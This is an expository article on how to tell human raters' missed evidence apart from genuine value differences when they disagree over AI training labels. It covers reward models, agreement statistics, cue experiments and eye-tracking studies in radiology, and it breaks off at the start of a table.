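# Telling missed evidence from differing values when evaluators disagree

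## Two causes of disagreement between raters

Developers of AI systems rely on raters (also called annotators, assessors or reviewers) to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a comment is abusive, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a code change is safe to merge. Raters often reach different verdicts on the same item, sometimes because one of them overlooked something that would have changed the verdict, and sometimes because they all saw the same thing but weighed it differently.

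Suppose two raters, Ruth and Omar, compare two AI answers to a parent's question about a feverish child. The long answer is warm, clear and well organised, but its last paragraph gives a dose ten times too high. The short answer is dull and correct. Ruth stops reading before the last paragraph and votes for the long answer, but she would change her vote if someone pointed out the dose. Omar reads to the end and votes for the short one. Two other raters, Ines and Paul, both notice that the dose is wrong. Paul votes for the short answer because he thinks a wrong dose ruins an answer. Ines votes for the long one because she thinks that parents check the packet anyway and that the rest of the answer is far more useful. Each pair casts one vote for each answer.

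Ruth's vote is a case of missed evidence, which is content in the item, or available with it, that a rater did not notice and that would have changed the rater's own judgment. If Ruth cared as little about the false dose as Ines does, missing it would not count, because noticing it would not have changed her vote. The false dose is the decisive passage, the part of the item that would change a rater's judgment if she noticed it. Ines and Paul have a value disagreement, which is one that remains when raters have noticed the same content and understood the question in the same way.

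### How votes become training data

Preference annotation means choosing the better of two AI answers. These choices are the usual training data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping how a chatbot behaves after its initial training on text. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two public collections of such judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four raters judged each pair and marked whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores stands in for a preference.

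Developers usually label each pair of answers by majority vote. They then use these labels to train a reward model, which scores AI outputs. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

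Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference. Their reward models predicted about as wide a score gap for these contested pairs as for pairs on which raters agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not fix this.

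*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) compares three ways to train a model on split votes, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. Under hard labels, a comment that two of the three called sexist counts the same as one that all three did. Under soft labels, the model learns a target of two-thirds sexist for the split comment. A perspectivist model predicts each rater's label separately, so it also records who dissented. Among the smaller models trained on this data, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions enabled a model to identify contested comments reliably. All three methods start from the votes, so none has any information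 about whether a dissenter read the comment properly.

### The steps of a judgment

A vote comes at the end of a chain of steps, and raters can part ways at any of them.

| Step | What can differ or go wrong | In the dosage case |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the content | A rater stops early or never opens a linked document | Ruth never gets to the last paragraph |
| Noticing it | The rater's eyes cross the passage and nothing registers | A tired rater skims over the number |
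| Understanding it | The text is ambiguous, or the rater lacks the knowledge to interpret it | A rater reads the dose and does not know that it is too high |
| Applying the criterion | The question leaves room for different readings | One rater takes "better" to mean safer, another takes it to mean better written |
| Weighing | Raters give the same facts different importance, or hold no settled view | Ines forgives the dose and Paul does not |
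| Reporting | A rater presses the wrong button | A rater prefers the short answer and clicks on the long one |

Raters can disagree because one of them didn't reach or notice some of the evidence, or because their values led them to weigh the same evidence differently. Value disagreements can be about things much less serious than a child's medicine. Zhang and colleagues found that the most frequent source of contested votes was differing taste in length, which played a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs they examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2.

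Ambiguity is the most familiar cause of disagreement other than missed evidence and differing values. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, wartime authorities used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. One rater may infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would otherwise be irrelevant, while another who takes the sentence at face value finds no stated relation between antibiotics and typhus. Both have read the whole sentence, and their disagreement doesn't come from their values.

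Vague criteria can cause similar disagreement at the next step. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the chatbot described itself as a server, in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited, and raters disagreed about which answer did what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues found underspecified requests of this kind in about a fifth of the contested pairs. Even when a question is clear, raters may answer a different one. In Aroyo and Welty's work, medical experts marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease in a sentence that did not state one, because they knew it was real. Lay raters read the sentence more literally and did not mark the relation.

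At the weighing step, a rater may find that they have no settled view on the question. An answer they give anyway is called a non-attitude. *Analyzing Disagreements* (Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier, 2008) reports something similar. Raters looked again, weeks later, at newspaper paragraphs they had marked as containing a metaphor, and rejected some of their own marks. Mistakes the first time would also explain some of these reversals. In either case, the original mark did not reflect a firm judgment that another rater could disagree with.

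Most existing classifications divide the causes differently. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort them by whether they originate in the data, the task design, or the rater. They add that these interact, since the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) borrow from survey research and treat a label as a measurement with error. In their basic model, a label equals the true label plus separate error terms for the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and situational lapses such as fatigue or distraction. For value-laden tasks, they allow the true label itself to differ between raters. They tested the framework on a dataset of people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for every component.

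Missed evidence can turn up in any of the three error terms. Long texts cause more errors for everyone, which looks like item difficulty. A habitual skimmer has a stable tendency, and her ratings may be hard to tell from those of someone with firm and unusual values. A rater who skims only on a bad afternoon adds to the situational term. Preference data has the same problem. The category "Errors" in *Diverging Preferences* covers both mistakes in an AI answer that some raters failed to detect and mistakes whose importance raters judged differently. It would include Ruth and Omar's disagreement as well as Ines and Paul's.

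### What agreement scores count

Before using a set of labels, researchers usually report how far the raters agreed. Simple percentages flatter the raters, because two people who vote at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement by multiplying, for each category, the share of items that one rater put there by the share that the other rater put there, then adding up the products. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each picks the longer answer 70 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The guide gives 0.6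 as the usual bar for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for crowdsourced labels because it can handle many raters and missing ratings. Alpha can also treat a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise using Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and alpha when different raters see different items.

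Agreement scores for preference data are low. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises wide gaps more than narrow ones. Scores this low could result from careless raters or from raters who want different things from a chatbot. In the worked example, kappa would be 0.52 whether the 20 disputed pairs were all like Ruth and Omar's or all like Ines and Paul's. More elaborate calculations on the votes alone cannot distinguish the two causes without extra assumptions.

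Agreement scores reveal little about how difficult or ambiguous a task is, or how attentive its raters were, according to *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023). *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes kappa for combining every kind of error into one number. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) advises treating agreement as an indicator that depends on context, not as an absolute measure of quality.

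High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee that their ratings are right. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that wrote its rules for classifying television violence so tightly that its raters agreed very well, but the raters put a show of funny home videos in the same class as an action crime series. Raters can also agree because they all missed the same evidence, for example if they all stopped reading before the last paragraph.

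### Noise, variation or failed reading

The oldest way to handle disagreement is to average it out. Xu and Jurgens trace the formal version to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one true but hidden label and that every rater has characteristic error rates. The method guesses the true labels, uses them to estimate how reliable each rater is, guesses the labels again with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats. Majority voting is a simpler, cruder alternative. Both methods rest on the idea that many judges are usually more correct than one. This is sound when raters make errors independently, but much less so when most of them miss the same hard-to-spot passage.

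Few researchers now defend treating disagreement between raters as noise in every kind of task, but the habit persists. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who searched research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading venues, describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation practice treats human disagreement as technical noise. The habit is harmless in some tasks. If raters count how often a name occurs in a document, only one count is correct, and Kraus and Kroll are surely right that researchers should minimise disagreement there.

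Aroyo and Welty wrote in 2015 that "disagreement is not noise but signal" and rejected the assumption that each example has one correct interpretation. They collected labels from many people per sentence, found that the spread of answers settled at about 15 people, and kept the whole spread. But they also wrote that disagreement can mean a worker is doing a poor job, and they classed as low quality anyone who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. That rule works for identifying spammers, but it would also flag a sincere person with a rare outlook and miss a good rater who skipped one paragraph.

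Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the name "human label variation" to differences between labels that are all plausible. The term excludes errors, which have causes such as lapses in attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid. The concept depends heavily on the assumption that people usually give their best judgment.

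In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) turned the idea into a programme called perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers gather many labels but may still reduce them to one. In its strong form, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. The programme extends to fields that look objective. In a radiology study the paper cites, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images with fairly high agreement (an alpha of 0.76), yet no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

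In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies human pluralism, whether or not it improves a model's performance. Where a system must settle on one answer, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling and publish the dissents. They distinguish variation from errors such as sloppiness or misread instructions, but concede that telling the two apart remains hard in practice. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, count a label as variation if the reason behind it is valid and as an error if the reason is invalid, so they had raters explain their labels and then judge the explanations. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping everything because all labelled data contains some noise, even when the task is subjective.

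A smaller group of researchers suspects that a dissenting rater may have missed something. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues had nine people read 2,364 paragraphs from British newspaper articles and mark those that contained certain kinds of metaphor. Even the most common kind appeared in only about 4% of paragraphs. A blank could mean either that the rater had considered the paragraph and found no metaphor or that they had overlooked one. The researchers therefore showed the raters the marked paragraphs again, along with some random ones. If a rater who had left a paragraph blank now accepted the metaphor, the researchers attributed the blank to a slip of attention. If the rater rejected it, they counted a genuine disagreement. They included the random paragraphs to guard against raters who accept whatever they are shown. Preference annotation has the same ambiguity. If a rater votes for a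 long answer that has a problem with a dose, the vote doesn't show whether the rater missed the problem or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a developer treats all the votes on the fever question as valid, and a third of the raters chose the long answer, most of them because they stopped reading early. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those votes gives the short answer a reward that is higher by ln(2), or about 0.7. If careful reading would have raised the short answer's share to 90%, the gap should have been ln(9), or about 2.2. Training therefore pushes the chatbot away from false doses much less than its raters would have wanted. A perspectivist model has the same problem at the level of individual raters, because it learns to predict Ruth's votes separately and represents the effects of her haste as part of her point of view.

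Deleting sincere minority ratings as errors does a different kind of harm. When one rater in three calls a religious rule about women's dress sexist, using the majority label removes her judgment from the training data, and a model that agrees with her is then counted as wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga note this second problem with majority labels in general. Xu and Jurgens warn that majority labels obscure the perspectives of minority groups in particular, and that on complex tasks the true experts may be in the minority.

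The majority can also be the raters who missed evidence. If two of three raters stop before the last paragraph and miss the false dose, the long answer wins the vote and is rewarded despite the error. Only Omar read the whole text, but his vote is discarded as noise, and a developer who checks raters by how often they match the majority will mark him down.

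## Why votes alone cannot show the cause

A count of votes merges two things: how many raters noticed the decisive passage, and what they decided once they had noticed it. A small model separates them. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many raters will reject the long answer about the feverish child, the one with the false dose in its last paragraph. Let d be the noticing rate, the probability that a rater notices the false dose. (From here on, d no longer stands for the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.) Let v be the probability that a rater who notices the dose rejects the answer, and b the probability that a rater who misses it rejects the answer anyway, perhaps because she likes short answers. Then

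P(reject) = dv + (1 − d)b

Suppose that b is 0, so nobody rejects the answer without noticing the dose. In a hasty group, raters notice the dose 60% of the time and always reject the answer when they do (d = 0.6, v = 1). In a divided group, everyone notices and 60% reject (d = 1, v = 0.6). Both groups split 60/40, but everyone who voted for the long answer in the hasty group missed the dose, as Ruth did, while nobody in the divided group missed it. A mixture of the two causes can also produce a 60/40 split. If d is 0.75 and v is 0.8, half of the votes for the long answer would change if the raters who cast them noticed the dose.

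Hiring more raters makes the 60% more precise but does not separate d from v. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 raters and about one point with 10,000, but with any number of raters, every combination of d and v whose product is 0.6 predicts the votes equally well. If b is also unknown, the problem gets worse, because there are three unknowns and only one number to estimate them from. For example, half of the raters might notice the dose and all reject the answer, while a fifth of the other half reject it for its length, which also gives a total of 60%.

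Economists have the same problem with a shopper who buys the same brand every year. She may like it best, or she may never have looked at the others. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) describes two usual ways to tell these explanations apart. One is to use extra data on what people looked at. The other is to find something that affects what people consider but not what they like, or the reverse. The second approach suggests an experiment for raters.

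### Directing raters to the passage

A cue is a prompt that directs a rater to a passage without saying how to judge it, such as "Please read the last paragraph again before you vote". Suppose the researcher gives this cue to randomly chosen raters, and it raises d to 1. The hasty group now rejects the long answer 100% of the time. The divided group stays at 60%, because all its members had already noticed the dose. The researcher needs random assignment because people who choose to read to the end may differ in other ways from people who don't.

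The size of the rise shows how many votes missed evidence accounts for, even if the researcher never learns d or v. Suppose the cue moves rejections from 60% to 80%. This could happen if three-quarters of raters notice the dose unprompted and four-fifths of all raters reject the answer once they know about it. It could also happen if 60% notice the dose unprompted and all of them reject the answer, while the other 40% care less about accuracy and only half of them reject it when the cue shows them the dose. In both cases, missed evidence accounts for the votes of 20% of the raters.

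The second possibility is realistic, since a rater who cares little about accuracy has little reason to read to the end. Researchers who try to recover d and v from choices often assume it does not happen. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019), an economics paper about people who look at only some of their options, makes the basic assumption that what people consider is independent of what they prefer. It then shows that researchers can recover both in some cases where the assumption fails, if each option has its own feature that varies separately.

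The cue experiment assumes that the cue changes what raters notice without changing how they weigh it, which is not a safe assumption. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) had 217 people choose between a sure number of points and a gamble, and timed the prompts to choose according to where people were looking. A 50% chance of 266 points was worth as much to them as a sure 100 when the procedure biased their gaze towards the gamble, but the gamble had to offer 283 points when it biased their gaze towards the sure option. The shift was small, at about 6%, and came on top of a real evaluation, since people did take the odds and the amounts into account. But a cue in a rating task also carries a hint, because a rater told to reread the last paragraph may well conclude that whoever wrote the instruction thinks something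 is wrong with it.

The experiment therefore needs another group whose cue points to an irrelevant passage, such as harmless advice to give the child plenty to drink. If those raters also reject the long answer more often, being told to look again makes people stricter in general. The researcher still needs the group with no cue, because an irrelevant cue can distract raters from the decisive passage.

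Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, found signs of this. They randomly assigned 1,337 online workers to see texts with no highlights, with highlights that were useful in none, a third, two-thirds or all of the texts, or with several people's highlights combined. The workers answered simple questions, such as whether a product review was about a book. When only a third of the reviews had useful highlights, workers were significantly less accurate than with no highlights. Useful highlights on every text saved time on two of the three tasks but did not significantly improve accuracy on any. On a question about whether a study involved older adults, median accuracy was 78% with useful highlights and 67% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

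Even the irrelevant cue is an imperfect control, because a cue about a dose sounds more ominous than one about drinks. A researcher could also move the false dose to the first sentence, where almost everyone will see it, and cue it there. Any rise in rejections would then have to come from how evaluators weigh the false dose.

### A cue experiment in a supermarket

*Salience and Taxation* (Chetty, Looney and Kroft, 2009) describes a real experiment of this type. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so the shelf price leaves it out. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers added tags showing the full price, including the 7.375% tax, to about 750 products in a Californian supermarket. Sales of those products fell by about 8% relative to untagged products in the same aisle and to two similar stores nearby. Given how strongly demand for such goods responds to price, a visible price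 rise of the same size would have cut sales by roughly 7 to 11%. The researchers concluded that most shoppers normally ignored the tax.

They also checked that the cue worked by showing students photographs of the shelves before the experiment and asking for the total bill for two items. With the ordinary tags, 18% of the students came within 25 cents of the right total. With the new ones, 75% did. Raters need a similar check, because if rejections stay at 60% with the cue, it may be that nobody read it. A researcher can ask raters after the vote which dose the answer gave. Suppose the cue raises noticing from 60% to 90% and rejections from 60% to 84%. Then the dose changed the verdict of 24 out of every 30 raters who would have missed it without the cue.

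A separate survey found that the typical shopper could correctly say whether a product was taxed for seven out of eight products. So most shoppers knew which products were taxed but didn't use that knowledge at the shelf. Similarly, a rater can know the correct dose for a child and still fail to notice a wrong one.

Chetty and colleagues could not rule out that the 750 new tags themselves discouraged people from buying from the aisle. New tags that repeated only the old price would have tested this by acting as an irrelevant cue. The researchers instead studied beer sales across American states. Increases in excise tax, which is included in the posted price, reduced consumption about ten times as much as similar increases in sales tax, which shoppers see only at the till.

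### How many raters a cue needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in rejections from 60% to 80%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm if the cue does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of raters needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78

or about 80 in round numbers, and 240 for the three groups together. A rise of ten points instead of twenty would take about 350 per group. MultiPref has four per pair of answers.

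Hiring 240 raters to settle one pair would cost too much, so the test suits classes of items. A developer could collect 80 answers with a false claim near the end and get one cued and one uncued verdict on each, from different people. The result would be an average for the class, so a 20-point rise with cueing could mean that missed evidence affects all 80 answers moderately, or that it affects half of them heavily and the other half not at all. The method also can't find errors that everybody has missed, because someone has to know where the decisive passage is to point it out.

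### Asking the same raters twice

Researchers can use repeated ratings without knowing where the passage is. Suppose the hasty group judges the same answers again, and a rater's chance of noticing the dose doesn't depend on whether she noticed it the first time. She rejects the long answer twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and accepts it twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so she agrees with herself 52% of the time. Raters in the divided group always agree with themselves if their values are fixed.

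Under these conditions, two rounds of votes are enough to calculate the noticing rate, d. The share of raters who reject the answer twice is d²v and the share who reject it in any one round is dv, so dividing the first by the second gives d. In the hasty group, d is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6, and in the divided group it is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

The conditions are strict, though. Some raters may miss the passage every time, for example because they never scroll down. Others may notice it every time but have no settled view about how much it matters. The table shows four groups that all split 60/40 on a single vote.

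| What happens in the group | Raters who give the same verdict twice | Rejections with a perfect cue |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater notices the dose 60% of the time, at random, and then rejects the answer | 52% | 100% |
| The same 40% of raters always miss the dose, and the rest reject the answer | 100% | 100% |
| All notice the dose, and the same 40% always forgive it | 100% | 60% |
| All notice the dose, but have no settled view and reject the answer 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 60% |

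Repeated ratings show which raters waver, but not whether they waver in what they notice or in how they judge it. They also can't distinguish a rater who always misses the dose from one who always forgives it. The cue can distinguish these causes, but it can't show whether a failure to notice is habitual. To learn both, a researcher has to combine the two methods.

Ecologists have long faced the same problem. A surveyor who hears no bird at a site doesn't know whether the site is empty or the bird was quiet, so surveyors go back. *Unraveling fine-scale habitat use for secretive species*, a study of toads, used repeat visits to estimate separately how many sites had toads and how often a visit detected them. An occupied site corresponds to a rater who would reject the answer if she noticed the dose, and a detection corresponds to her noticing it.

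Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, show how the standard model for estimating occupancy from repeated visits fails when birds are much harder to detect at some sites than at others. In one imaginary landscape, birds occupy 50% of sites, and each visit to an occupied site has an 80% chance of detecting them. In another, birds occupy 80% of sites, but detection is close to certain at some and close to impossible at others. With two visits per site, surveyors would find birds on both visits at 32% of sites in the first landscape and 31% in the second, and would never find them at 52% and 51%. The model therefore gives similar occupancy estimates for both, 50% for the first and 52% for the second, though the true figure for the second is 80%. Even after ten visits, its estimate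 for the second is only 64%. More visits don't help if detection at a site is impossible, just as more ratings from the same person don't help if that person never reaches the last paragraph.

### What statistical models of raters assume

Researchers rarely run cue experiments. Instead, they usually fit a model to a table of votes. Dawid and Skene, who worked on patient records, introduced the oldest of the standard models in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The model has a hidden true category for each item, an overall frequency for each category, and a response matrix for each rater. For every true category, the matrix lists the probability that the rater will give each possible label.

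*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters label an item as 1 and a third labels it as 2. The probabilities of the three raters giving these labels are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1 if the item is truly in category 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 if it is truly in category 2. Multiplying each set of probabilities together, and then by the frequency of the category, gives 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2. The item therefore has an 89% chance of belonging to category 2, despite the majority vote, because the third rater is more accurate than the other two and category 2 is more common.

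If the true category of the long answer in the fever case is "reject", the matrix entry for how often a rater rejects such answers is her own value of dv + (1 − d)b. This model therefore combines the noticing model's three numbers into one. A rater who overlooks 40% of false doses and a rater who forgives 40% of them get the same entry. Both count as inaccurate, because the model allows only one true category per item. The model also doesn't separate wavering from stable differences, because it treats each label as a fresh random draw from the matrix.

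Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true category. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts where the errors were not independent, because annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no rater parameters, so it turns a 60/40 split into the same score gap, ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.41, for both the hasty group and the divided group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The term covers both differences in raters' values and noisy decisions, and whether a rater reached the last paragraph also fits the definition.

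A Bradley-Terry model provably ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers, if the training data cover all pairs evenly. Missed evidence can therefore change which answer ranks first, as well as shrink the gap between scores. Suppose a short, correct answer beats a long answer containing a false dose 60% of the time. Against a third, rambling answer, the long answer wins 95% of the time and the short one 70%. The long answer's average is (0.40 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.675 and the short one's is (0.60 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.65. The reward model therefore ranks the dangerous answer first, although most raters preferred the short one in direct comparisons. If the 40% who chose the long answer noticed the false dose and forgave it, the ranking at least reflects what people want. If they missed it, the ranking rests on an oversight, but the same votes produce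 the same model.

### Models that allow for more than one truth

Giving each rater her own parameters can show who tends to disagree, but not why. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to try to separate carelessness from real differences of opinion. Its model assumes that each group of raters, defined by age or gender for example, has its own correct label for each item. For each item, a rater either gives her group's label or "spams", meaning she labels from a personal habit unrelated to the item. The model estimates how often each rater spams and what each group's labels are.

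In simulations with 150 raters, 80% of them in a majority group and 20% in a minority, the estimates of raters' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that allows only one truth per item. So the method can separate random errors from systematic differences between groups. But the simulated spammers picked labels at random, whereas a skimmer judges most answers well and goes wrong on those whose flaw comes late. If one group skims more than another, perhaps because its members work on their phones, the model will estimate that this group finds false doses acceptable. It could also attribute Ines's considered vote to spam if most people in her group side with Paul.

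The measurement framework of Chew and colleagues comes closer to separating values from failures of reading. In the version for value-laden tasks, a rater's true label combines a shared interpretation with a stable personal difference, which they call interpretive variation. Measurement error is whatever makes the label she gives differ from her true label. In one of their examples, which is very close to missed evidence, two raters both think sarcasm is offensive, but one habitually misses subtle cues and twice marks a sarcastic remark as inoffensive. When she reviews her labels later, she disagrees with them, whereas a rater who really thought the remark harmless would still agree with hers.

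They applied this idea to the VariErr data, in which four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and judged the explanations for the labels two months later. They counted a label as an error if the rater who gave it later rejected its explanation. The error rate varied greatly between raters but hardly at all between items. The odds that a rater departed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, but the odds that she later rejected the explanation for her own label were about a third lower. This is decent evidence that many of the dissenters meant the labels they gave.

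The weak point is the second look, because a rater who misses the sarcasm again will stand by her label, and her oversight will then count as interpretive variation. Repeated labels would at least separate passing lapses from stable differences, but the VariErr analysis has few of them. Its two "trials" per label are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the explanation into account, so they reveal little about how a rater varies from day to day. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that with few raters and few repeats, the components can be hard to tell apart. They also point out that two raters may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as judging a pair of sentences by how many words the two sentences share.

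### Subjectivity as an explanation

Without direct evidence of why raters disagree, people tend to judge the cause by how subjective the task seems. Disagreement about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog probably comes from a mistake or a blurred picture, while disagreement about whether a comment is hateful probably comes from different views. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that this reasoning is circular. Researchers take variation in the labels as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. Gruber and colleagues think a systematic way to measure subjectivity is essential for separating real variation from noise, but they don't offer one.

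Suppose a developer sees a 60/40 split on the fever question and concludes that helpfulness is a matter of taste. On that view, both groups' votes are legitimate, so nobody checks whether 40% of the raters stopped reading early.

A more sophisticated analysis can be circular in the same way. Chew and colleagues advise developers to preserve disagreement when stable differences between raters account for most of it. But raters who always skim will also differ stably from the rest, so a developer who follows the advice will preserve disagreement caused by skimming. Avoiding this requires evidence from outside the labels. If a cue works, rejections rise by 40 points in the hasty group and don't rise in the divided group, whatever the developer believed beforehand about how subjective the question was.

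## How eye tracking separates kinds of missed finding in radiology

Besides running a cue experiment, researchers can get evidence from outside the votes by recording where people look. An eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye, films its reflection on the cornea, and calculates gaze direction from the reflection's position relative to the centre of the pupil. When people look at a still picture, their eyes pause on one spot for a tenth of a second or more, then jump to another, about four times a second. Researchers call the pauses fixations. To find out whether someone looked at a particular thing, they draw a boundary around it to mark an area of interest, then add up the time the eyes spent inside. This total, the dwell time, has no single meaning because people look longer both at things that are hard to make out and at things that are informative, as Brunyé, Drew and colleagues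 (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*.

Asking people where they looked is a poor substitute for eye tracking. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had paused. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked.

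Radiology is a good field for testing what gaze can reveal. A lung nodule, a small growth that can be an early sign of cancer, has a definite position in the image, so a researcher can check whether a radiologist's eyes went there. The researcher can also know the right answer, for example by adding an artificial nodule to a normal X-ray. The right answer is harder to establish with real patients. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that a panel of radiologists may have to decide it by consensus, and that getting a group of them to agree that a chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious is surprisingly hard.

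### Three ways to miss a nodule

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody used eye movements to sort the nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. If a radiologist's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away), they called the miss a search error. If the gaze came that close but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, they called the miss a recognition error, because the radiologist had not picked out the nodule from the background. If the gaze stayed longer, they called the miss a decision error, on the theory that the radiologist had picked out the nodule as a candidate and then wrongly dismissed it.

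About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. So in 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. If the theory behind the categories is right, only the search and recognition errors can be missed evidence, because in a decision error the radiologist noticed the nodule and misjudged it.

Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), found no search errors. They gave seven radiologists 120 chest X-rays containing 81 nodules, and tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 of the images. Those four had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half as long as they looked at the nodules they found. They looked for more than a second in 65% of misses, but for less than a second in 80% of cases where they correctly passed over a healthy area. The missed nodules did not differ significantly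 from the others in size, sharpness or contrast, so faintness is an unlikely explanation. Manning and colleagues concluded that most of the misses were failures of interpretation.

Both results come from test sets in which nodules were common. Nearly half of the images in the 2004 study contained at least one, whereas fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer. In a laboratory search task that Brunyé and colleagues cite, people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only 70% when 1% did. Brunyé and colleagues attribute this partly to people giving up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Search errors may therefore be more common in a clinic than in these experiments.

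### How the split changes with the task

An X-ray flattens the chest into one picture, so ribs and blood vessels can overlap a nodule. A CT scan produces a stack of slices, sometimes as many as a thousand, for the radiologist to scroll through. Each nodule is less ambiguous, but there is far more to search. Drew and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for nodules in lung CT scans, and Williams and Drew (2019) report in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* that decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses.

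Radiologists in the same experiment searched in two ways. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the whole stack, then moved to another part and scrolled again. "Scanners" looked all over each slice and moved slowly through the stack. Scanners made more search errors and drillers more recognition errors. Drillers performed better overall, but they also tended to read more CT scans each week, so their technique may not be the reason.

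The mix of errors differs in other kinds of scan. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of image slices through the breast, readers who missed a mass had usually looked at it briefly. In about half the cases where they missed microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), they had not looked at them. Search errors are rare in 3D colonography, where the radiologist watches a virtual flight through a reconstruction of the patient's colon.

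| What the reader missed | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
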